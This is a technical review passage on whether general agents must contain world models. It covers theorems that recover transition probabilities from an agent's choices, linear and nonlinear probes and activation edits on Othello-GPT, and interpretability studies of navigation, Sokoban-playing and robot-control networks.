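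The simplest goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. An investigator can combine these simple goals into a sequence that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of simple goals in the sequence is the combined goal's depth $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding the engineer.

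The agent's policy is deterministic and can depend on the whole history, but it need not be optimal. Its failure rate $\delta$ is measured against the best possible agent, so if the best agent would achieve some goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 54% of the time. This condition must hold for every goal up to depth $n$. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training, architecture or rationality.

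For any such agent with $n$ greater than one, the policy determines an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each transition probability $p$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.10 for goals of depth 50 and about 0.03 for goals of depth 500.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof is a recipe for getting the estimate out of the agent. Imagine a delivery robot in a building with a sticky door. Whenever the robot stands at the door and pushes, it gets through to the next room with probability 0.3. The investigator gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

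- flash its light, then push the door on 25 separate visits and get through *at most* $k$ times
- sound its horn, then push the door on 25 separate visits and get through *more than* $k$ times

The light and the horn only show which alternative the robot has chosen, and any two actions would do. After that first action, the robot can't improve its chances by being clever, because it can always get back to the door eventually, has no deadline, and has to push each time. The number of successes therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a biased coin, and the best possible chance of achieving each alternative depends only on $p$ and $k$.

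| $k$ | Best chance of at most $k$ | Best chance of more than $k$ | Choice of a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | horn |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.66 | horn |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.49 | either |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.32 | light |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | light |

A perfect robot would switch from the horn to the light at $k = 7$, the median number of successes. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 may take the worse alternative only if its chance is at least 90% of the better one's. This is true only at $k = 7$, so the robot must switch at 7 or 8. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32, within 0.02 of the truth. Each try uses two steps of the goal and the signal uses one more, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. At that depth, the general formula guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.10, because it has to hold for every failure rate below one.

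The robot's first action shows whether it chose the light or the horn, so the investigator does not need to look inside the robot or even let it push the door. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The investigator does have to know that the robot is competent, because a robot that chose between the light and the horn arbitrarily would also produce a number, but a meaningless one.

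For any failure rate below one, the error the formula permits shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore make choices that reveal the world accurately, if it keeps up that rate over deep enough goals. In practice, the permitted error can still be larger than the probability of a rare event. If something happens once in a thousand tries, then with $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 500, the permitted error is about 0.002. An agent could behave as if the event never happened, or as if it were three times as common, and still meet the condition. If an action always has the same result, the permitted error is zero. The moves of the grid robot in the first section are all of this kind, so an agent that met the condition on that floor would reveal the crate's position exactly.

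### Goals that end at the next step

The error formula is no use for goals of depth one. To find out whether this was a weakness of the proof or a fact about agents that pursue only immediate results, Richens and colleagues proved a second theorem. It shows that if every goal has to come true immediately after the agent's first action, even a perfect policy gives no bound on any transition probability.

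This is because such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how good it is. Suppose two buttons each open a hatch with the same probability. Always pressing the left one is optimal whether that probability is 1% or 99%. Any choice of actions is optimal in a world where all actions work equally well, so the agent's choices can never rule out such a world, whatever its probabilities are.

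The second theorem applies to the lowest layer of Allen, which only had to move away from nearby objects. Herbert's task and catching a fly ball both take many steps, but neither is a counterexample to the first theorem, which requires success at a variety of goals that take several steps. Connell fitted Herbert's rules to one errand. Nobody could give Herbert a new goal, so nobody could learn from its choices what it would have done with one. The robots cited in the case against central models do not meet the theorem's condition.

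### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the recovery procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering.

With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 for goals of depth 10, falling to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. With only 500 steps, deeper goals hardly helped, and the error was still 0.155 at depth 600. More experience made a bigger difference than deeper goals, presumably because questioning the agent can only recover what it has learned.

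All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The procedure still recovered the probabilities accurately when the agents did well on average, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula. This is encouraging, because real agents are unlikely to be reliable at every goal.

The experiment tested only agents with an explicit world model, which each agent learned from its wandering and then used to plan. The procedure recovered a good approximation of that model from the agent's choices alone. This confirms that the method works where a model is known to exist, but it provides no evidence about agents whose designers did not build one in.

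### New surroundings

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that face changes in the world instead of changes in their goals. An agent that can adapt to a large enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what.

Richens and colleagues show that this demands strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, a warning light and a bell might always go on together when a robot opens a fire door. To pursue goals in that building, the robot only needs to know that opening the door leads to both. It doesn't need to know whether the light triggers the bell or the bell triggers the light, because the transition probabilities are the same either way. But if an electrician disconnects the light, only a robot that knows which one triggers the other can tell whether the bell will still ring.

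### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. Few robots satisfy the second assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If an agent acts at random, the investigator checks which signal is more likely and finds the value of $k$ at which this changes. The method works only if the failure rate is below one half. A robot that chose between the light and the horn by tossing a fair coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would contain no information about the door. Below that limit, the estimate still becomes exact as goals get deeper, though the guarantee is weaker. An agent that acts at random can therefore get by with somewhat less knowledge of its world,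 but it still needs some.

The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot that could never tell where it was would still have to reveal how often the door opens, because the goals in the proof have no deadline. A robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door and push it 25 times, and it is as likely to succeed as any other agent. Only its first decision, between the light and the horn, requires knowledge.

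Cifuentes points out that these goals refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, the theorem would fail in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the best policy would no longer depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make it fail. Real robots get tasks that someone can check and that must be finished on time, so the result does not yet cover the cases where partial observation matters most.

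Cifuentes also makes the goals much simpler. The original goals have to cover all 480,700 orders in which exactly seven of 25 pushes can succeed, but his version needs only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. If a perfect robot facing the sticky door has to choose between one success and three failures in a row, it will choose the failures, which have a probability of 0.34. If the choice is between one success and four failures in a row, the probability of the failures falls to 0.24, and the robot will choose the success. Those two choices are enough to show that $p$ is between 0.28 and 0.32. Richens and colleagues had used goals of this kind in their experiment, and Cifuentes proves that the error falls faster with depth than their original formula guarantees.

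### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the idea of an agent equally reliable at every goal. In a large world, no agent can explore everything, so its knowledge will be accurate in some places and wrong in others. One poorly understood region can invalidate a guarantee that covers all goals, even if the agent never has to go there.

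They support this with a proof that an imperfect agent cannot keep its failure rate under any fixed bound less than one across goals of unlimited depth, because small failures compound. An agent that is 95% as successful as the best agent at some task will be less than half as successful at doing the task 14 times in a row. Richens and colleagues' theorem still stands, because it only needs the bound to hold up to a chosen depth.

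The impossibility proof is also limited to agents without memory, whose action depends only on the goal and the current state. Such an agent can't follow an instruction to push the door once and later sound the horn at the same spot, because it does the same thing every time it is there. The agents in the original theorem can use their whole history.

The more useful part of the work is a way to certify single transitions. For each one, Lu and colleagues construct goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. In the case of the door, the robot would choose between getting through *exactly* $r$ times and exactly $r + 1$ times. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is below one half, its choices determine the probability with an error of at most

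$$\frac{1}{2(m+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p)$$

where $m$ is the number of tries. The agent may be hopeless everywhere else. The next table compares the guarantees for the sticky door, with $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

| Guarantee | 25 tries | 250 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0.097 | 0.031 |
| Cifuentes, random policies | 0.178 | 0.043 |
| Lu and colleagues, one transition | 0.050 | 0.029 |

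The transition-by-transition guarantee is the tightest for short goals. But its second term doesn't depend on the number of tries, so in this example the guarantee can't fall below 0.026, while the other two keep shrinking as the number of tries grows.

Certification also needs the true probability, or a good independent estimate of it, as a reference. It can therefore check an agent's choices against what the examiner already knows about a transition, which limits its use in an audit. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, its behaviour can mislead, because an investigator can construct a false model of the world in which the same choices look competent.

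An experiment in a maze of 625 cells illustrates the difference. With a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the best route. With a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned its routes with an explicit model learned from experience.

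### From recoverable information to an explicit model

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and present this as an answer to Brooks. Whether it answers him depends on what counts as a model. On the loosest usage, which Zhu also mentions, every policy contains a world model. The theorem covers only agents that are competent at many goals that take several steps, and shows that their choices contain accurate information about what actions do. In the terms used here, such an agent has an implicit world model of transitions as well as states.

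It does not follow that the agent contains an explicit model. Two robots could have the same policy even though only the first has a component that predicts what actions will do. The first stores a table of transitions and searches it for a plan whenever it gets a goal. The second stores a list of the actions the first would choose for every goal and every history it could meet. Because their policies are the same, the recovery procedure returns the same probabilities for both, and no theorem that uses only the policy as evidence could distinguish them.

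One reply is that the second robot could not exist. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no memory could hold an answer for each. A real agent must compress the answers somehow, and an obvious way is to store the transitions once and work out the answers from them. This is a good reason to expect something like a model in a very general agent. But it rests on limits of memory and computation, not on the theorem, and it doesn't show that the compressed form has a separable part that the rest of the agent consults.

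The argument from memory is also weaker for the goals that the proof uses, since there are few of them. To answer all the questions about 25 pushes of the sticky door, a robot needs to store only the number 7. That number is a record of how often the door opens, and the procedure reads it correctly, but the robot might still be unable to use it for anything else, such as deciding whether to take another corridor. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks could give an agent enough information to handle any task in principle. An outsider could plan with the recovered probabilities, but it doesn't follow that the agent can. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

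The procedure estimates the real transition probabilities, assuming that the agent succeeds in the real world. These need not match what the agent itself takes to be true. An agent with an excellent model but a poor planner would fail the condition, and the procedure might never detect its knowledge. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that assumes the agent's choices are nearly the best ones according to its own model, accurate or not. This variant recovers the agent's model, but it assumes that the agent has one.

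They also infer that any sufficiently capable agent must encode the model in its activations, because the activations determine the policy. This is right if "activations" means the activations across all goals taken together. The procedure combines an agent's answers to many questions, and the activations behind each answer need only determine that answer. So a network could meet the theorem's condition even if no probe could read the whole transition function from its activations at any one moment.

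## Reading and editing the board state in game-playing transformers

The theorems let researchers infer what an agent knows from its choices, but researchers can also look for that knowledge in the agent's activations. The standard test case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, pass a sequence of words or other symbols through a stack of layers.

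Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with four discs in the middle at the start. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. Nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours. The network's only task was to predict the next move, and training did not reward good play.

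The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that open with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still 0.02%.

Given only a list of moves, a person would find the legal next moves by keeping track of the board, which takes some work. Suppose Black has discs on D4 and E5, White has discs on E4 and D5, and Black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between two black ones, so it turns black. White replies at C6, which encloses the same disc on a diagonal and turns it white again. D5 has changed colour twice but does not appear in the list of moves, which is just "C5, C6".

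### Training and scoring a probe

After each of its eight layers, Othello-GPT has 512 activations for the latest move. A probe for D5 takes these numbers as a vector $x$ and gives a probability for each possible state of the square: black, white or empty. A linear probe has the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $W$ is a table of weights with three rows of 512. Each row produces a weighted sum of the activations, which is the score for one label. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that add up to one. Scores of 2, 0 and −1, for example, become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

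To train the probe, the investigator runs the network on many games and records the activations together with the true board. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, give the usual measure of error, which training makes as small as possible:

$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct label for example $i$. With the scores above, the loss is 0.17 if the first label is correct and 3.17 if the third is, so the loss is largest when the probe is confidently wrong. Training changes only $W$, not the network. The investigator then counts the probe's mistakes on new games.

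That count is hard to judge without a baseline, since even a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore also trained probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, whose activations still contain some information about the moves.

Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly. The best had an error rate of 20.4%, compared with 27.6% at the same layer of the untrained network. They then tried a nonlinear probe, which has an extra layer between the activations and the scores. Its error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

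### When the probe does the work

A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it might be computing the board from a record of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to the original Othello result. The comparison with the untrained network only partly answers it, by showing that the probe could not compute the board from random activations. Training might still have put the record of moves into a more convenient form without producing a representation of the board.

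John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this problem, called a control task, in 2019. They gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. For Othello, one could give each of the 60 possible moves one of three arbitrary labels and train the probe to predict the label of the latest move. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its selectivity. If the gap is small, the probe's success on the real task is weak evidence about the network. However, a control task measures how well a probe can memorise, which is different from how well it can work out a board from a list of moves.

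A more direct remedy is to allow only simple probes, usually linear ones, but on Othello-GPT the linear probes had failed.

### Mine and yours

Earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. In the example, after Black plays C5, it is White's turn and the black disc on E5 is "yours". After White plays C6, it is Black's turn and the same disc is "mine". With these labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer, compared with at most about 75% using black and white.

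The relationship between the two sets of labels explains why such a small change mattered so much:

| Disc | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| mine | black | white |
| yours | white | black |

Suppose the activations contain one number for whether a disc belongs to the player to move and another for whose turn it is. The disc is black if it belongs to the player to move on black's turn, or to the opponent on white's turn. A linear probe scores each combination of owner and turn by adding the two numbers with fixed weights. The two black combinations together include each owner and each turn once, and so do the two white ones, so both pairs have the same total score. The black combinations therefore cannot both score higher than the white ones, whatever the weights, even though the network has all the information. A nonlinear probe can combine the two numbers in other ways, which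 is why it succeeded.

A failed probe may therefore only mean that the investigator was looking for the wrong concept. Because the rules are the same for both players, a piece's ownership is more useful than its colour for finding legal moves, even though colour seems the natural distinction to someone watching a game. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also suggest that whether a representation is linear can depend on the concept chosen. For example, a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects represents distance nonlinearly but represents squared distance, the quantity used in the law of gravity, linearly.

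The finding has held up in other networks. In 2025, researchers trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on several variants of the rules at once. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" still worked, though less well than in networks that had learned a single variant. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduced a probe that treats the square and its state as two factors, instead of learning separate directions for every square.

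### What the moves already give away

Even 99% accuracy could be unimpressive if the list of moves made the board easy to guess. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each probe's accuracy $A$ between two reference points. The floor $F$ is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling $C$ is the best that anyone could do with the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

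$$U = \frac{A - F}{C - F}$$

In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used a description of which squares had been played, by which player and how long ago, ignoring the colour changes when discs are flipped.

| Labels | Probe | Floor | Accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | linear | 80% | 74.5% | −30% |
| black, white, empty | nonlinear | 80% | 89.2% | 45% |
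| mine, yours, empty | linear | 81% | 98.6% | 92% |

The linear probe for colour did worse than a classifier that ignores every flip. The linear probe for ownership recovered nearly all the information that flips add, so Othello-GPT must have computed most of their effects. The nonlinear probe was less accurate here than in the original study, probably because Garg trained it on only about 4,700 positions per square.

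Garg's baseline, which ignores flips, is a stricter standard than the untrained network. It has an error rate of about 20%, compared with about 26% for probes on random weights. The original linear probes also had error rates of roughly 20%, so their small advantage over the untrained network was not evidence that they had detected flips.

The result depends on the choice of floor. With a floor based only on the square's position and the move number, the linear colour probe would recover 33% of the headroom and look moderately successful. Garg also points out that estimating flips by rules of thumb would raise the floor and reduce the share that any probe recovers. The 92% therefore shows that the activations contain the effects of flips, but not how the network calculates them.

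### Changing the board

These scores don't show that Othello-GPT uses the board to choose its moves. Testing that requires an intervention, which changes the activations partway through the computation and then lets it continue. In the position after C5 and C6, Black can legally play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If D5 were black instead of white, D6 would no longer be legal, but B7 and F3 would be. An investigator can leave the input moves unchanged, edit the activations to represent D5 as black, and check whether the network's predictions change to match.

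Li and colleagues made such edits with their nonlinear probe. They reversed the method used to train it, keeping the probe fixed and adjusting the activations in small steps until its output matched the altered board $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Editing a single layer did not work well, because the next layer could restore the original disc from information that the edit had not changed. Starting at the fourth layer and repeating the edit at every later layer gave the best results.

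To score each edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on the altered board, took the same number of top predictions from the network, and added the number of illegal moves predicted to the number of legal moves missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each illegal prediction counts twice because it also displaces a legal move, so the network made about six wrong predictions per hundred edits.

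Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, and the average was only 0.06 errors. The network could not have learned which moves usually follow such positions. When they edited squares one at a time to see which affected a given prediction, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

Nanda and colleagues found a simpler way to make the same edits. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the linear probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, about as good as the more elaborate method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) also reports nearly perfect edits with linear directions. These results help answer both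 objections to probes. If the probe had worked out the board itself, or had found information that the network ignores, we wouldn't expect adding its directions to produce the right legal moves.

The internal board explains only part of the network's predictions. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the network first had the whole board right with the layer at which it first had all the legal moves right. From around move 30, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer. Most empty squares are legal late in a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Even so, editing the internal board in the second half of games changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use more than one method to predict legal moves. Under the definition that Li later published with Viégas and Wattenberg, its board is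 causal but probably not causally complete.

### A collection of local rules

Showing that a network represents the board and uses that representation does not explain how the network computes it. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot replay the game by applying the same flipping rule after every move, because it would need a layer for each of up to 60 moves and it has only eight.

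In 2024 Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager proposed that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. They found a neuron in an early layer that applies one such rule. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, it marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is right when the new disc has enclosed B4 and C4 against that player's disc on D4. But the move might have been legal because it enclosed discs along a diagonal, in which case the discs in row 4 may not have changed. Later layers then have to correct the neuron's output.

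In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such rules. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, which predicts how active the neuron will be from the answers to at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons had trees that accounted for more than 70% of the variation in their activity. The other neurons may follow longer rules or contribute to computations spread across many neurons.

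Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network depends on these neurons. A move to a given square might be legal because of a diagonal in one position and because of a row in another. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the other did. Averaged over all 60 squares, the probability of the move fell by 0.057 in the first kind of position and by 0.031 in the second. For the 48 squares away from the centre, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind of position and 0.76% of the second. The neurons do roughly what their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to predict the move.

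Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, takes such findings as a reason for doubt. She accepts that there is some evidence that transformers trained on narrow domains such as Othello have world models, but sees competing evidence that their abilities come from bags of heuristics rather than from world models like those people have.

The two descriptions are more compatible than this suggests, because a network can use a bag of heuristics to calculate the board. The trees test whether squares are mine, yours or empty, so the rules in layer 5 take the board as their input. The trees also worked about as well when Singh and colleagues replaced the true board with the probes' readings of the network's activations. Local rules in the earlier layers seem to build up the board, which local rules in layers 5 and 6 then use to find legal moves. However, the neurons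 are evidence against the idea that Othello-GPT learned a single compact rule for flipping discs and applies it everywhere.

The hypothesis can also be made too flexible. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* argues that neural networks in general consist of simple local functions, and that a world model is probably itself a set of them. It concedes that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if enough of them are allowed, and that researchers find simple rules more easily than complicated structures. The hypothesis is only worth testing if it limits the number of rules or predicts where they will fail. A network that relies on local rules, unlike one with a general rule, should make errors in positions its rules don't cover. The successful edits to impossible boards are some evidence against such errors, but each edit changed only one square.

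All these studies concern the state of the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for information about the rules of play. They inserted illegal moves into games and found that linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves. The probes could also distinguish between illegal moves to an occupied square, those that enclose nothing, and those that would have been legal on the opponent's turn.

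Cao and colleagues also built a detector without labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and looks for a change in that distance around a suspect move. Given one illegal and one legal move, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). They have not yet tried to edit these signals, so it isn't known whether the network uses them. A signal that a move broke the rules also wouldn't be a prediction of the board after a legal move.

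There is better evidence of looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network learned to choose strong moves, not just legal ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network's activations represent the best moves later in the game, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations.

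## Probing agents that navigate, plan and manipulate

Othello-GPT only predicts moves, so it never has to use its internal board to achieve anything. Researchers have applied the same methods to agents that learned to act, including one that navigates houses, one that plays a box-pushing puzzle, and robot arms. Nobody gave these agents a map, a planner or the task of predicting the world. The evidence can support three increasingly strong claims: that the activations contain information about the world, that the agent uses this information, and that the agent uses it to compare possible futures before acting.

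### Maps in the memory of a blind navigator

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to walk through houses without vision. Each agent receives its goal as coordinates, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start, and a sensor reports how far it has moved and turned. It can go forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees either way, or stop. It has no sensor for walls, not even touch. Its policy is a recurrent network, which carries a memory of 3,072 numbers from one step to the next. The only training signal was a reward for approaching the goal quickly and stopping there.

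In houses it had never visited, the agent reached 95% of its goals. Its routes had an efficiency score of 62.9%, where 100% means always reaching the goal by the shortest path. A simple rule modelled on insects, tested for comparison, heads straight for the goal and follows any wall in the way. It scored 46%, even with an oracle telling it whether to turn left or right.

The agent doesn't have to work out its position, because the sensor supplies it, as the beacon did for the grid robot, but it can only infer walls from failed attempts to move forward. A linear probe on the memory detected collisions with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This is modest evidence of a map, because the latest sensor reading is almost enough to reveal a collision. But the memory also holds much older information. When the researchers limited the memory to a single step, the agent nearly always failed,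 and its performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of walking.

The team then trained another network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of a walk. The drawings had an average overlap score of 32.5% with the true plans, compared with 12.5% for drawings from the memory of an untrained network guided along the same paths. Part of each drawing came from the decoder, which had learned from other houses that a wall often has another wall parallel to it.

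The researchers got better evidence by transplanting the first agent's final memory into a second blind agent, which had learned in other houses to use such memories. They sent the second agent from the same start to the same goal, and its routes scored 85.0%. The fairest comparison is with second agents that began with a blank memory or the memory of an untrained network, and both scored 13 points lower. The transplanted memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so it was not merely a list of movements to repeat. The second agent left out the first one's detours and sometimes cut across floor that the first had never walked on.

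The memory therefore contains a usable record of the layout. But the evidence that the first agent uses this record as a map is indirect, because the researchers did not edit a wall into its memory to see whether it would turn. The memory also shows little sign of a plan. A decoder could recover the agent's position from a hundred steps earlier to within about a metre, but it could predict the agent's future position better than chance only over short periods, such as ten steps.

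Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, intervened on a maze agent trained by reward alone. Disturbing the dimensions of its activity that were most informative about its behaviour made it navigate much worse. This shows that the agent needs those dimensions, but a more specific intervention would edit its activity so that it went somewhere predictable.

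### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards over 250 million steps, with no component for predicting what its moves would do. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates all these numbers three times before each move, in rounds called ticks.

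The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, from the 32 numbers at one square, which way the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the game. Both probes did far better than probes given the board itself, even when those were also given the eight surrounding squares.

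When the box probe's outputs are drawn as arrows across the whole board, they usually form routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grow forward from a box, and others grow backward from a target. In some levels, the arrows first show an obvious but blocked route, then switch to a longer one.

Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows matched its later moves better. That alone might only mean that the network was settling on a plan, whether good or bad. But extra time also helps this type of network solve more puzzles, and this benefit appeared during training at about the same time as plans that the probes could read.

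To test whether the agent follows the plan, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate arrow at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with edits that used random directions of similar size.

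| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Random edit | Box takes long route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and purpose-built. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own network of the same design and tested it on hard levels. Their box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Edits made with this probe could redirect a box in at least one new direction 82.5% of the time, but edits to the agent's own path worked only 20.7% of the time, so the plan seems to be mainly about the boxes. The team found no sign that the network assigned values to alternative plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search among them.

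A year later, several of the same researchers studied this network's internal workings in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that the plan can be read without a probe. Of the 96 numbers the network stores for each square, 59 belong to what they call path channels. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will go right.

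The weights between these channels build the routes. When "right" is active at one square, the weights activate it at the next square to the right, which is where the push would leave the box. These weights therefore encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition model. Other weights build routes backwards from the targets. Walls contribute negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. Where two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker, which is the kind of selection that the earlier study failed to find.

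Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased did not fully explain the difference. The researchers also multiplied the route-building weights by 1.4, which made longer routes stable. The agent then solved a level of 40 by 40 squares, although it had trained only on boards of 10 by 10. The researchers found the same mechanisms in four other networks.

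This is the strongest evidence of the three main cases because it covers the information in the network, how the network uses it, and much of the planning procedure. The explanation is still partial, with 21 channels unlabelled. The designers had made planning easier to learn by giving the network a memory laid out like the board and applying the same weights at every square. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but left open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

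### What OpenVLA's activations predict

OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, trained to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. Its input includes a picture of the scene, so finding the scene in its activations would show very little. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, therefore looked for information about how the scene was going to change. They took the network's initial encoding of the picture at time $t$, averaged it over all parts of the picture to get $e_t$, and trained probes to predict the difference

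$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

from the activations at time $t$, for $K$ of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps.

They used 400 episodes of simulated tasks and scored the probes by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\Delta e$ that the predictions account for. The best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 for the next step, depending on the set of tasks, and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Baseline probes trained on $e_t$ itself did worse in every case. An early version of OpenVLA showed a much less consistent advantage over the baseline.

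Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model of transitions, but there is a simpler explanation. OpenVLA has to output the robot's next movement, so its activations should contain more information about that movement than the initial encoding does. Moving the arm left changes the picture in a predictable way, and the probe can learn this from examples, so the knowledge of what the movement does would be in the probe rather than in OpenVLA.

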